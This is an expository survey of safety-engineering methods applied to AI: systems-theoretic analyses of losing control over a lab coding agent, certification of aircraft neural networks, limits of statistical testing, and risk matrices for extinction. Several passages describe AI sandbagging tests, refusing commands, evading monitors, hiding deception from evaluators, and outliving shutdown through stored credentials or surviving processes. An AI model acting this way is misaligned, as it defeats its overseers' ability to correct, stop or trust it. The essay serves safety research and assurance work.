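Two recent studies apply this kind of reasoning to loss of control over AI. People use that term for anything from a powerful model escaping its developer to a society slowly becoming dependent on AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) try to make the term more precise in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA, treats every accident as a loss of control over some process.

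Their main product is a table of prompts for analysts who have reached the last two steps of STPA. For each part of a control loop, it lists ways an AI could make that part fail. For example, the operators may underestimate the AI because it deliberately did badly in tests, or they may know they should shut it down but hesitate because their revenue depends on it. The AI might also reject a genuine command because it takes the operator for an impostor. Or it might understand the system better than its operators do, and refuse a command that would have caused a hazard.

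The paper also describes how controls can weaken before anything goes wrong. A company that has had no accidents may relax its rules, although it may only have been lucky. The paper recommends regular audits and a safety review whenever the system changes, much as nuclear operators review plant modifications.

The study covers only the simple case of people controlling a process that contains an AI, and only once that process is in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting AIs, AIs that alter their own training, and the managers and regulators above the operators. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to apply, but this is weak evidence because they had written the table themselves. They did not compare it with other methods and do not claim it is the best one.

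They also leave open whether STPA would work for an AI much more capable than people, because if nobody can control such a system, no control structure will be adequate. They say an analysis could still be useful if it shows designers that they should not build the system.

### A coding agent inside a lab

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a more specific system, a coding agent that a lab's own engineers use. Such an agent writes code, runs commands and changes software that the whole company shares, possibly including the software that monitors the agent. The paper defines loss of control here as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

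They had no access to a lab, so they described a generic one using public documents, mainly the policies and model reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with laws such as California's SB 53, which requires labs to publish safety frameworks. They assumed that the lab already had sensible safeguards: monitoring software, human review of code, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running the agent.

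The authors decided against older methods. A fault tree needs an identifiable event that starts the accident, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also rejected numerical estimates because there have been no catastrophic cases to count. They instead used three other methods, each of which led to a different kind of finding.

#### STECA: responsibilities that outsiders cannot verify

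Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for reviewing a system while it is still a plan. Analysts read a document describing how people intend to run the system and check whether every control action has someone to perform it and feedback to guide it, whether each safety task has someone responsible for it, and whether the controllers coordinate. Labs do not publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one from the labs' public sources.

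The result was about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources describe the technical safeguards in some detail but are vaguer about who is in charge of them. They mention four tasks without naming anyone to do them:

- maintaining the rules on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing the regular summaries that the law requires
- pausing or restricting the agent when confidence in it falls
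- reporting incidents to the regulator

They also describe sandboxes and lists of permitted commands without naming anyone who keeps the underlying rules up to date.

These are gaps in the public record. As Carlucci and colleagues say, a lab may well have someone in charge of each task. Their generic lab is also a composite, so a gap in it does not show that any particular company has failed to assign a task. Outsiders still cannot check whether someone is in charge, which matters most for legal duties.

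The authors report that a named executive can expand the agent's deployment before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching power to reduce it. This finding looks weaker than the others because their own table of controls gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. They may mean that nobody has clear authority to pull back a model already in use, which would be a narrower gap.

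#### STPA: interventions that come too late

For STPA, the authors simplified the lab to a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting directly or indirectly on the company's code. They identified eight hazards, including safeguards that no longer match what the model can do and an agent that works faster than people can detect a problem and step in.

The main example is the command to shut down an agent. The oversight team may give the right command after the harm is done. This can happen without anything breaking, because the warning might sit in a queue, or the team might see it at once and then wait for permission to act. According to the public sources, the delay between an agent's action and human review is around 30 minutes. At one command every ten seconds, an agent would run 180 commands in that time.

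Even a command issued promptly can fail to work as intended. An engineer may withdraw the agent's access to a system while the agent still has a stored credential that works. Shutting down the agent may leave other processes it started still running. Automated systems may already have copied its faulty code elsewhere. These are among the study's most useful results because a lab could test for all three problems before an emergency.

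#### FRAM: safeguards that wear away

Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assume that every control works, then ask whether normal variation in people's work could still add up to something dangerous. They describe each activity by its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. They then trace how variation in one activity affects the others.

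The authors modelled six activities and found four ways in which safeguards could wear away:

- **Drift.** Staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything and leave the review process unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the controls.
- **A new model.** The lab upgrades the agent overnight, while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
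- **Saturation.** The agent's code gradually becomes the standard against which people and tests judge its later code, including its mistakes.
- **Anchoring.** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation first and then checks whether the code matches it, rather than asking independently whether the code is safe.

Drift resembles common-cause failure but happens more slowly. The same policies shape the programmers' work, the agent's restrictions, the code review and the monitoring. If those policies become too lax, all four weaken together, even if a diagram shows them as independent.

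FRAM fits this case imperfectly. Analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people should work. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evades its monitors, one of the cases that most worry AI safety researchers, would break that assumption. Carlucci and colleagues also report two patterns that they dropped, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software maintenance.

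### Does STPA find what model tests miss?

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that all three methods produced findings that tests of the model alone would not have produced. This is true partly by definition, because a test of a model cannot reveal facts about the company, such as that nobody is in charge of pausing the model. It is harder to tell whether STPA does better than other ways of examining the company, such as a HAZOP or an afternoon's discussion among experienced engineers.

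The study had no comparison group that could answer this. The authors ran the analysis and judged the results themselves, and they warn that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. For the STPA part, a language model generated about 250 candidate scenarios, which the authors say were independently verified. A separate instance of the model sorted them into 35 general types. The authors therefore describe the results as candidates, not a complete list.

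The two studies are also not independent of each other. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both, and both teams thank Simon Mylius for his advice. Barrett and colleagues cite Mylius's 2025 study as evidence that STPA can find causes of failure that less structured methods may miss.

The Codex work can be roughly compared with the 2026 study, though neither was designed for this. The 2026 study warns that engineers may come to trust a coding agent too much and stop checking its output. The 2022 team had already listed nearly the same hazard without using STPA. But the Codex list has nothing as specific as a stored credential that remains after permission is withdrawn. STPA may be more helpful for working out how a known hazard could arise than for discovering the hazard. This is only a guess, because the two analyses covered different products and were done by different people four years apart.

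The evidence for STPA is better in other industries. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified the cause. Leveson developed STPA, so she is not a neutral judge of it. The Japanese space agency also tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft. Kim reports in lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that STPA found everything in the fault tree analysis, as well as design flaws and software errors.

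Engineers have to spend time on every false alarm, so a longer list is not necessarily better. The comparisons with hidden accidents are more convincing because they check the analysis against something that really happened. A lab could run the same test by giving several teams a description of a system from before an incident, asking each to use a different method, and seeing which methods predicted the cause.

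Neither AI study reports that a scenario it predicted later occurred. Some of the 2026 study's source documents already described agents getting around their sandboxes, so a scenario of that kind would not count as a prediction. Carlucci and colleagues say that they have not confirmed in practice the hazards they identified, and that doing so would require data that only the labs have.

They suggest that labs measure how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much code each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to the sandbox rules exist and how old they are. Labs would publish summaries and give an auditor the sensitive details in confidence. The drift scenario would be among the easiest to check. If exceptions pile up over a year while reviewers fall further behind, the safeguards are probably weakening as predicted. If neither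 happens, that lab can give the scenario lower priority.

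## Certifying neural networks for aircraft

Airliners already rely on software whose failure could kill everyone on board, and regulators approve that software under detailed written rules. In 2019, two standards bodies set up a joint committee to work out how neural networks could meet rules of this kind, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the committee's draft standard. Certification has proved hard even though the networks considered in this work mostly do one narrow job each, which makes aviation a fairly easy setting in which to certify a learned system.

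### What DO-178C demands

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which both American and European regulators accept. It sorts software into levels A to E by how bad a failure would be. Flight controls are typically at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Software at level D can cause only minor problems, such as some extra work for the crew.

At level A, engineers break the requirements down until each one is precise enough to program. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

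Suppose a program stops the pump on the pressure tank when:

pressure is high OR (60 seconds have passed AND the outlet valve is closed)

The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for level A:

| Test | Pressure high | 60 seconds passed | Valve closed | Pump should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
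| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pressure, tests 1 and 3 only in the valve, and tests 3 and 4 only in the time. If the programmer had typed OR instead of AND, the pump would stop in test 1, revealing the mistake.

Coverage also helps engineers find code that no requirement calls for. If tests written from the requirements never run a line of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line does something unintended.

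### Why a neural network passes too easily

The program that runs a neural network is a short loop. For each artificial neuron, it multiplies the inputs by the network's weights, adds up the results and, in a common type of network, replaces a negative total with zero. Apart from when to stop looping, the program's only decision is whether a total is negative.

In a network with hundreds of neurons, almost any input gives some neurons negative totals and others positive ones. One test can therefore reach full coverage, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out. The paper is by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the network useless, but the coverage report would almost certainly still show 100%.

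Tracing fails too, because no single weight belongs to a requirement. Engineers therefore lose their usual way of finding unintended behaviour.

A more ordinary problem arises when engineers convert a network trained on powerful computers to run on a small one in the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's outputs slightly, so Bezzecchi and colleagues want engineers to check the installed version as well. Aircraft engineers know how to do this extra work.

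### ACAS Xu, the favourable case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated in advance how good each possible manoeuvre would be in each situation and stored the scores in a table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it in under three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks and introduces a program, also called Reluplex, for proving properties of them. Mykel Kochenderfer, the Stanford aerospace researcher, co-wrote the paper.

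There are 45 networks, each for a different combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft reach a similar altitude. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: a gentle or sharp turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons between its inputs and outputs, for a total of 13,305 adjustable parameters.

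The proofs are easiest to follow on a network with one neuron. Suppose it reads the tank's pressure *p* and calculates:

h = max(0, p − 6)

score = 2h − 1

The pump stops when the score is above zero, and the requirement is that it stops at any pressure of 7 or more. The prover searches for a pressure that breaks the requirement, taking the neuron's two states in turn:

- **Neuron off.** Here h = 0, so *p* is at most 6. The requirement only concerns pressures of 7 or more, so there is nothing to find.
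- **Neuron on.** Here the score is 2(p − 6) − 1 = 2p − 13, which is at least 1 when *p* is 7 or more. The pump stops.

No violation exists, so the requirement holds for every pressure of 7 or more, including untested ones. If the requirement had started at 6.2, the search would have found a counterexample, because the score there is −0.6.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so they have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a neuron into two cases only when necessary. But Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

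One of the properties they checked is that "clear of conflict" must not get the best score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. They proved this for all 42 networks they checked it on. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

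The prover also found faults. When the other aircraft is distant and slow, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option, but nearly all of the 36 networks checked broke this rule for some input. Ordinary testing could easily have missed those inputs.

Each proof covers one piece of advice at one moment, whereas a near miss unfolds over many moments, so the proofs do not show that two drones will never collide. Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates, which could in principle invalidate a result. Still, the proofs are much stronger evidence than a coverage report.

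It was possible largely because the table already existed. The designers had worked out the right answers before anyone trained a network, so they had something precise to compare it with. Frontier models have no such table. GPT-3 is a useful comparison because OpenAI published its size, although it is small by today's standards:

| | One ACAS Xu network | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 numbers | Up to 2,048 word fragments, from a vocabulary of about 50,000 |
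| Output | 5 scores | Text |
| Parameters | 13,305 | 175 billion |
| Reference for right answers | The score table | None for most uses |

GPT-3 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the ACAS Xu network. Better provers might handle larger networks, but they would still need a property to prove. "The other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to write "the user is trying to build a weapon" as a formula over word fragments. Whether anyone ever could is part of a wider dispute about specifying general intelligence.

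### The European rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper of March 2024. Engineers cannot justify each weight in a network, so they have to justify the data and the training instead. EASA calls this learning assurance. Engineers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. They test the network on separate data and quantify how much worse it could perform on inputs it has never seen. They also keep records that link the final network to its raw data.

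In a diagram, this adds a second V to the usual V of requirements and tests, making a W. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

EASA said it would at first accept no machine learning in items at levels A or B. It would allow networks trained on labelled examples up to level C, and those trained without labels only up to level D. EASA also divides AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 they assist a person, at Level 2 they can act while a person oversees them and can override them, and at Level 3 they act with little or no human involvement. The 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2.

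In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The draft is guidance and not yet law.

The rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

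In the meantime, EASA can approve individual projects under special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Developers are still showing EASA cautious designs. In September 2026 the agency was considering ten finalists in an AI competition, including a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options. According to Ryan, its maker told pilots that they would still make the decisions.

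### The American approach and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap contains principles but no detailed certification rules. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. The roadmap also recommends starting with systems that can do little damage.

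Collins Aerospace offered such a system, a network that suggests a fuel-efficient or otherwise favourable cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a much heavier algorithm. Collins and the FAA classed it at level D because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues see this as proof that existing processes can certify new algorithms, but the evidence is modest because one of them works for Collins and mistakes matter little at level D.

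Both regulators are waiting for the joint committee's standard, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the committee's European half, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition of the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Engineers may not use it if a hazard assessment puts the system above level C. It also leaves out cybersecurity, human factors and reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate study of reinforcement learning for June 2027. Training method alone would exclude a frontier language model, because labs use reinforcement learning heavily.

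For air traffic control software, which has its own scale of levels, the draft allows machine learning one level higher than EASA said in its 2024 paper that it would accept.

The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft pays too much attention to how engineers develop a network and too little to the finished product. It wants engineers to measure properties such as the network's expected error, how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly, and how it behaves outside its intended conditions. I expect most AI labs would sympathise, since they also judge models mainly by testing them. But a measurement of expected error is reliable only if the test data resemble real flights, and to check that, the FAA would have to ask how engineers collected the data.

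### Two reports that doubt the whole approach

Even careful learning assurance may not be enough. The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5% once counted as excellent in image recognition, while critical subsystems must fail less than once in a billion. It calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

The two figures measure slightly different things. A camera takes many pictures a second, so a system can tolerate one misread picture if it reads the next ones correctly. But 5% is 50 million times one in a billion, and errors on successive pictures of the same scene tend to be correlated. The statistical question of how far testing alone could close such a gap also arises for frontier models.

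The committee is also worried about unfamiliar inputs, because a network is unreliable outside the range of its training data. With images, that range is hard even to define, since any two pictures differ in thousands of pixels. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost any topic. The committee's main finding, though, is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods and cultures and hardly talk to each other.

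*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a paper for the New Lines Institute, a US foreign-policy think tank, builds on the committee's argument. Carchidi thinks a safety-critical system needs guarantees that it will be accurate and will give the same answer to the same input, and that higher test scores do not provide these guarantees. In one of his examples, a block-stacking puzzle, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only about 24% of those that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved them all.

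Those results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of how today's models would score. The planner's perfect record is still instructive because, as with ACAS Xu, the guarantee depended on somebody having specified the problem, in this case with a complete formal description of the blocks and the permitted moves.

Carchidi wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules. The National Academies committee is less hopeful about current versions, finding that they do well mainly in simulations and struggle with unfamiliar tasks.

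### Letting something simpler carry the argument

Engineers can also avoid having to prove the network safe by putting a simple program, called a runtime monitor, between the network and the machine. The monitor checks each output and switches to a basic backup if the output breaks a rule. In the tank example, a network could read the gauge and control when the pump stops, while an ordinary pressure switch cut the power at the limit. The engineers would then certify the switch, and the network's errors would mostly cause delays.

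Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. It uses neural networks but keeps parts of the original table on board as a safety net.

Regulators accept some of this reasoning. EASA expects that engineers will not always be able to fully explain a network, and asks them to deal with the remaining risk by other means. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. But under EASA's 2024 paper, engineers cannot lower the assurance level of an item inside a machine-learning component, so they cannot use the surrounding safeguards to justify checking the network less thoroughly.

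A monitor needs a rule it can check and a backup that works in time. A drone that gets bad advice at altitude may be able to fall back on a standard turn, but an aircraft a few metres above the runway has fewer options. The backup is often the pilot, and EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The Codex team had the same concern about programmers who stop checking the model's suggestions.

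Restricting the conditions in which the network operates makes the monitor's task easier, provided that the system can detect when it has left those conditions. A line of code can check altitude or speed, but doing the same for camera images is an open research problem, according to the National Academies committee, because existing methods have difficulty recognising unfamiliar inputs.

For frontier models, the approach works best where a conventional program can check the whole answer, such as a formal mathematical proof. It works less well for ordinary text, because the monitor has to recognise harmful content and is usually a learned system itself. A monitor trained on data similar to the model's may miss the same things the model does, which would be a common-cause failure.

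A coding agent falls in between. Engineers can write a sandbox that controls which files the agent may change, and they can test that sandbox to the DO-178C standard. But they cannot use the sandbox to determine whether the code the agent writes inside it is safe to use.

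## Failure rates and risk matrices applied to frontier AI

Aircraft engineers work to a numerical target for catastrophic failures. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare how engineers develop systems with such targets to how labs develop AI. They presented the paper in November 2024 at a UK AI Safety Institute conference on safety frameworks in Berkeley. Both work on assurance for critical software and were among the first to propose structured safety cases, but they call themselves outsiders to AI.

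Their account of critical-systems engineering has eight steps:

| Step | Example from an autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the pilots, the sensors and how they fail |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
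| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | A new fire extinguisher can itself fail, so it goes back through step 3 |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | The design of the control program |
| 7. Build the system and verify it | Code reviews, automated code analysis and tests |
| 8. Make the safety case | An argument that the other steps were good enough |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7. They trace the accidents to step 5 and the steps that feed into it. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight control program whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

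Steps 1 to 5 of this process are difficult for a frontier model because its developer doesn't know what customers will build with it, and the last two are difficult because nobody knows in detail how it produces its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest applying the whole process to some representative applications, including everyday ones. They warn that a minor risk can become intolerable when a product repeats it on a vast scale.

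They also complained that the 2024 safety frameworks relied on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and on adjusting the model in response. They wanted separate safeguards around the model. By 2026 the labs' public documents described monitors and sandboxes, so this complaint is partly out of date.

### How long a test would take

The aviation target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

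Testing cannot show that a system meets the target. If a system fails in any given hour with probability *p*, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance is about 5% when *pn* is 3, so a system with a failure rate of 3/*n* or worse would pass an *n*-hour test at most one time in twenty. Engineers who see no failures in *n* hours can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

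| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would be expected after 114 years.

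Labs are better placed because they can easily copy a model. If a million copies each answered a prompt every ten seconds, they would answer three billion in about eight hours. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work in cases like this, where engineers can feed a system inputs much faster than it would receive them in use.

The result would still be much weaker evidence than the arithmetic implies. The formula only works if the test prompts are a fair sample of real ones, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot use a program's reliability in one setting to predict its reliability in another. People use general-purpose models for almost anything, and attackers look for prompts that nobody has tried. Somebody also has to judge three billion answers. If the judge is another model that never recognises a certain kind of harmful answer, every answer of that kind will pass.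 Even a failure rate of one in a billion would mean an average of one failure a day if customers send a billion prompts a day.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures get fixed first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence of reliability afterwards. This matters more for a learned system, because further training to fix one behaviour can change others.

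Engineers therefore get much of their confidence from knowing how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument covers every condition, including untested ones, and is much stronger than a calculation that a meltdown would probably not set off an explosion. Labs have little such knowledge of their models, so they have to rely on testing them from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives "very low confidence".

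### How sure the engineers have to be

A safety case has to state how safe the system is and how confident the engineers are in that judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that uncertainty about safety claims is inevitable and needs formal treatment.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that an emergency shutdown system fails less than once in a million uses. If the expert is wrong, the system might, at worst, fail every time. The overall chance of failure could then be as high as about 1 in 100, almost entirely because of the 1% chance that the expert is wrong. To support a figure of about one in a million, the expert would need to have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, or know something about how badly the system could behave if the claim were wrong.

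This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby say that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday ones. Good ordinary practice is enough for a manufacturer of home fridges, but applying it more carefully won't produce a flight control system. Engineers need different methods for that, and usually a more conservative design.

Their own method, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter way to write a safety case. They first proposed it in the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In an ordinary safety case, the evidence may merely make a claim more plausible, but each step of an Assurance 2.0 argument should normally be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true.

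Suppose a model fails all 500 questions a lab asks it about making nerve agents. The lab would like to conclude that the model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. To do that, it needs a theory of why failing these questions rules out helping in other ways. Aircraft engineers have such theories for some of their tests, including the level A coverage test for software, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation lacks them.

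The method also requires engineers to write down their doubts, called defeaters, and either refute each one or accept it as residual risk. One defeater here is that the model recognised the test and hid its ability. The engineers then ask how much more likely the result is if the useful claim is true than if it is false. A model that cannot help will fail every question. If a model that can help had a 50% chance of hiding this throughout the test, the result would be only twice as likely if the claim is true, which is weak evidence. If that chance were 1%, the result would be 100 times as likely, which is strong evidence. The strength of the evidence from the 500 failures therefore depends on a probability that the test did not measure.

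A finished case should also be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. This standard is very hard to meet for a frontier model. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in the manifesto that more rigour can help innovation rather than slow it down. For frontier AI, though, Assurance 2.0 is mainly useful for finding the gaps in an argument, because researchers still have to develop the missing theories.

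### The refinery engineer's matrix

The former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published in December 2025 starts from a risk matrix, the kind of grid that Khlaaf's team used for Codex. The refinery version gives likelihoods in powers of ten instead of words and covers a fixed period, usually a year. The essay gives four examples, with made-up probabilities:

| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
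| A valve releases steam and scalds a worker | 1 in 10 |
| An old tower collapses and kills bystanders | 1 in 100 |
| A heat exchanger explodes and maims someone | 1 in 1,000 |
| A gas leak poisons an operator | 1 in 10,000 |

The colour of each cell determines what managers should do. They may tolerate an orange risk under close watch until they can reduce it. If they cannot reduce a red risk even temporarily, they may have to shut down the whole plant. Companies reportedly try everything to avoid a shutdown, often including motivated reasoning.

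By one rough estimate, a well-run refinery routinely accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. That is about the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a much higher risk, a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1 in 100. But astronauts know the risk and choose to take it, unlike most people whom a frontier model might harm.

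The essay also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. Drivers notice a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until they need it. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can stick open unnoticed until a furnace malfunctions and somebody has to cut off its fuel.

Training may turn an AI model's evident failures into hidden ones. Researchers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them by putting it in a simulated situation where it has a reason to. If they then train the model to pass that test, it may stop deceiving people, or it may get better at recognising tests and concealing what it does. A refinery can check a valve by closing it, but a lab that has trained a model against its own test has made that test less reliable as a check. If the model is concealing deception, some of the trials counted as failure-free in the 3/*n* formula would be failures that nobody saw.

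Above all, the author demands that labs state their residual risk. In mature industries, the people who decide on a risk normally see an estimate of it before and after the proposed safeguards, which shows how much the safeguards reduce it. The author knew of no major lab that had published such an estimate in concrete terms. The author admits that most companies keep these estimates private, but thinks that labs owe the public one because the public bears the risk.

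### Putting extinction on the matrix

The essay then places human extinction on the grid. Engineers look for the worst credible scenario, which for a nuclear plant could be a reactor explosion but not a meteor strike. The author treats extinction from AI as credible because many people acknowledge that it could happen. For the likelihood, the author uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. This places extinction far into the red zone, and the author bases the conclusion about halting operations on that result.

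The author lists several objections to this comparison. The survey figure is a total for the whole field, not a yearly risk for one project, and it leaves out the benefits of AI. The time span and the number of projects are easy to correct for. If the 5% applies to a century, the yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000. If ten labs share that risk equally, each is responsible for about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is lower than the refinery's limit.

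But the refinery's limit is for one death. If the tolerable risk fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about 1 in 80 trillion a year. Extinction would still be in the red zone even if the survey's estimate were a billion times too high.

This makes the conclusion look very robust, but it also means that the matrix adds little to the argument. The result is the same whether the likelihood is 5% or one in a billion, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether extinction counts as a credible scenario. A survey is unlikely to persuade people who doubt that it does. The entries on a refinery's matrix come from years of failure data and detailed models of how the plant works, whereas the survey collected opinions about something that has never happened. Those opinions are a good reason to analyse the hazard carefully, but they are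 a poor basis for estimating its likelihood.

The essay's example from the Manhattan Project suggests what a better source would look like. Some scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. The scientists could settle the matter because they understood the physics well enough to calculate the answer. The argument about fissile material in a reactor is of the same kind, but nobody can yet make such an argument for a superhuman AI.

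The author estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together, these would lower a 5% risk to 1 in 20,000 at best, still well above Compton's limit. The author calls these reductions very rough and gives no calculation for them.

### Nuclear risk assessment adapted to AI

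In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers try to calculate such numbers instead of asking for them directly. They break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the results. Besides fault trees, they use event trees, which run forward from the first fault and branch wherever a safeguard might work or fail.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method for general-purpose models. Assessors go through a list of the system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the outside world, as well as the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they write scenarios that end in harm. These include cases where the AI fails at a task and cases where it succeeds at something harmful, which a search for malfunctions would miss.

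Each scenario gets one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood. The likelihood levels are broad bands, from better than 1 in 10 down to less than one in a trillion. The assessors get there by multiplying:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 for three steps gives 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Assessors can use test results to help estimate the probability of a step. For example, if red-teamers got past a filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how often an attacker would.

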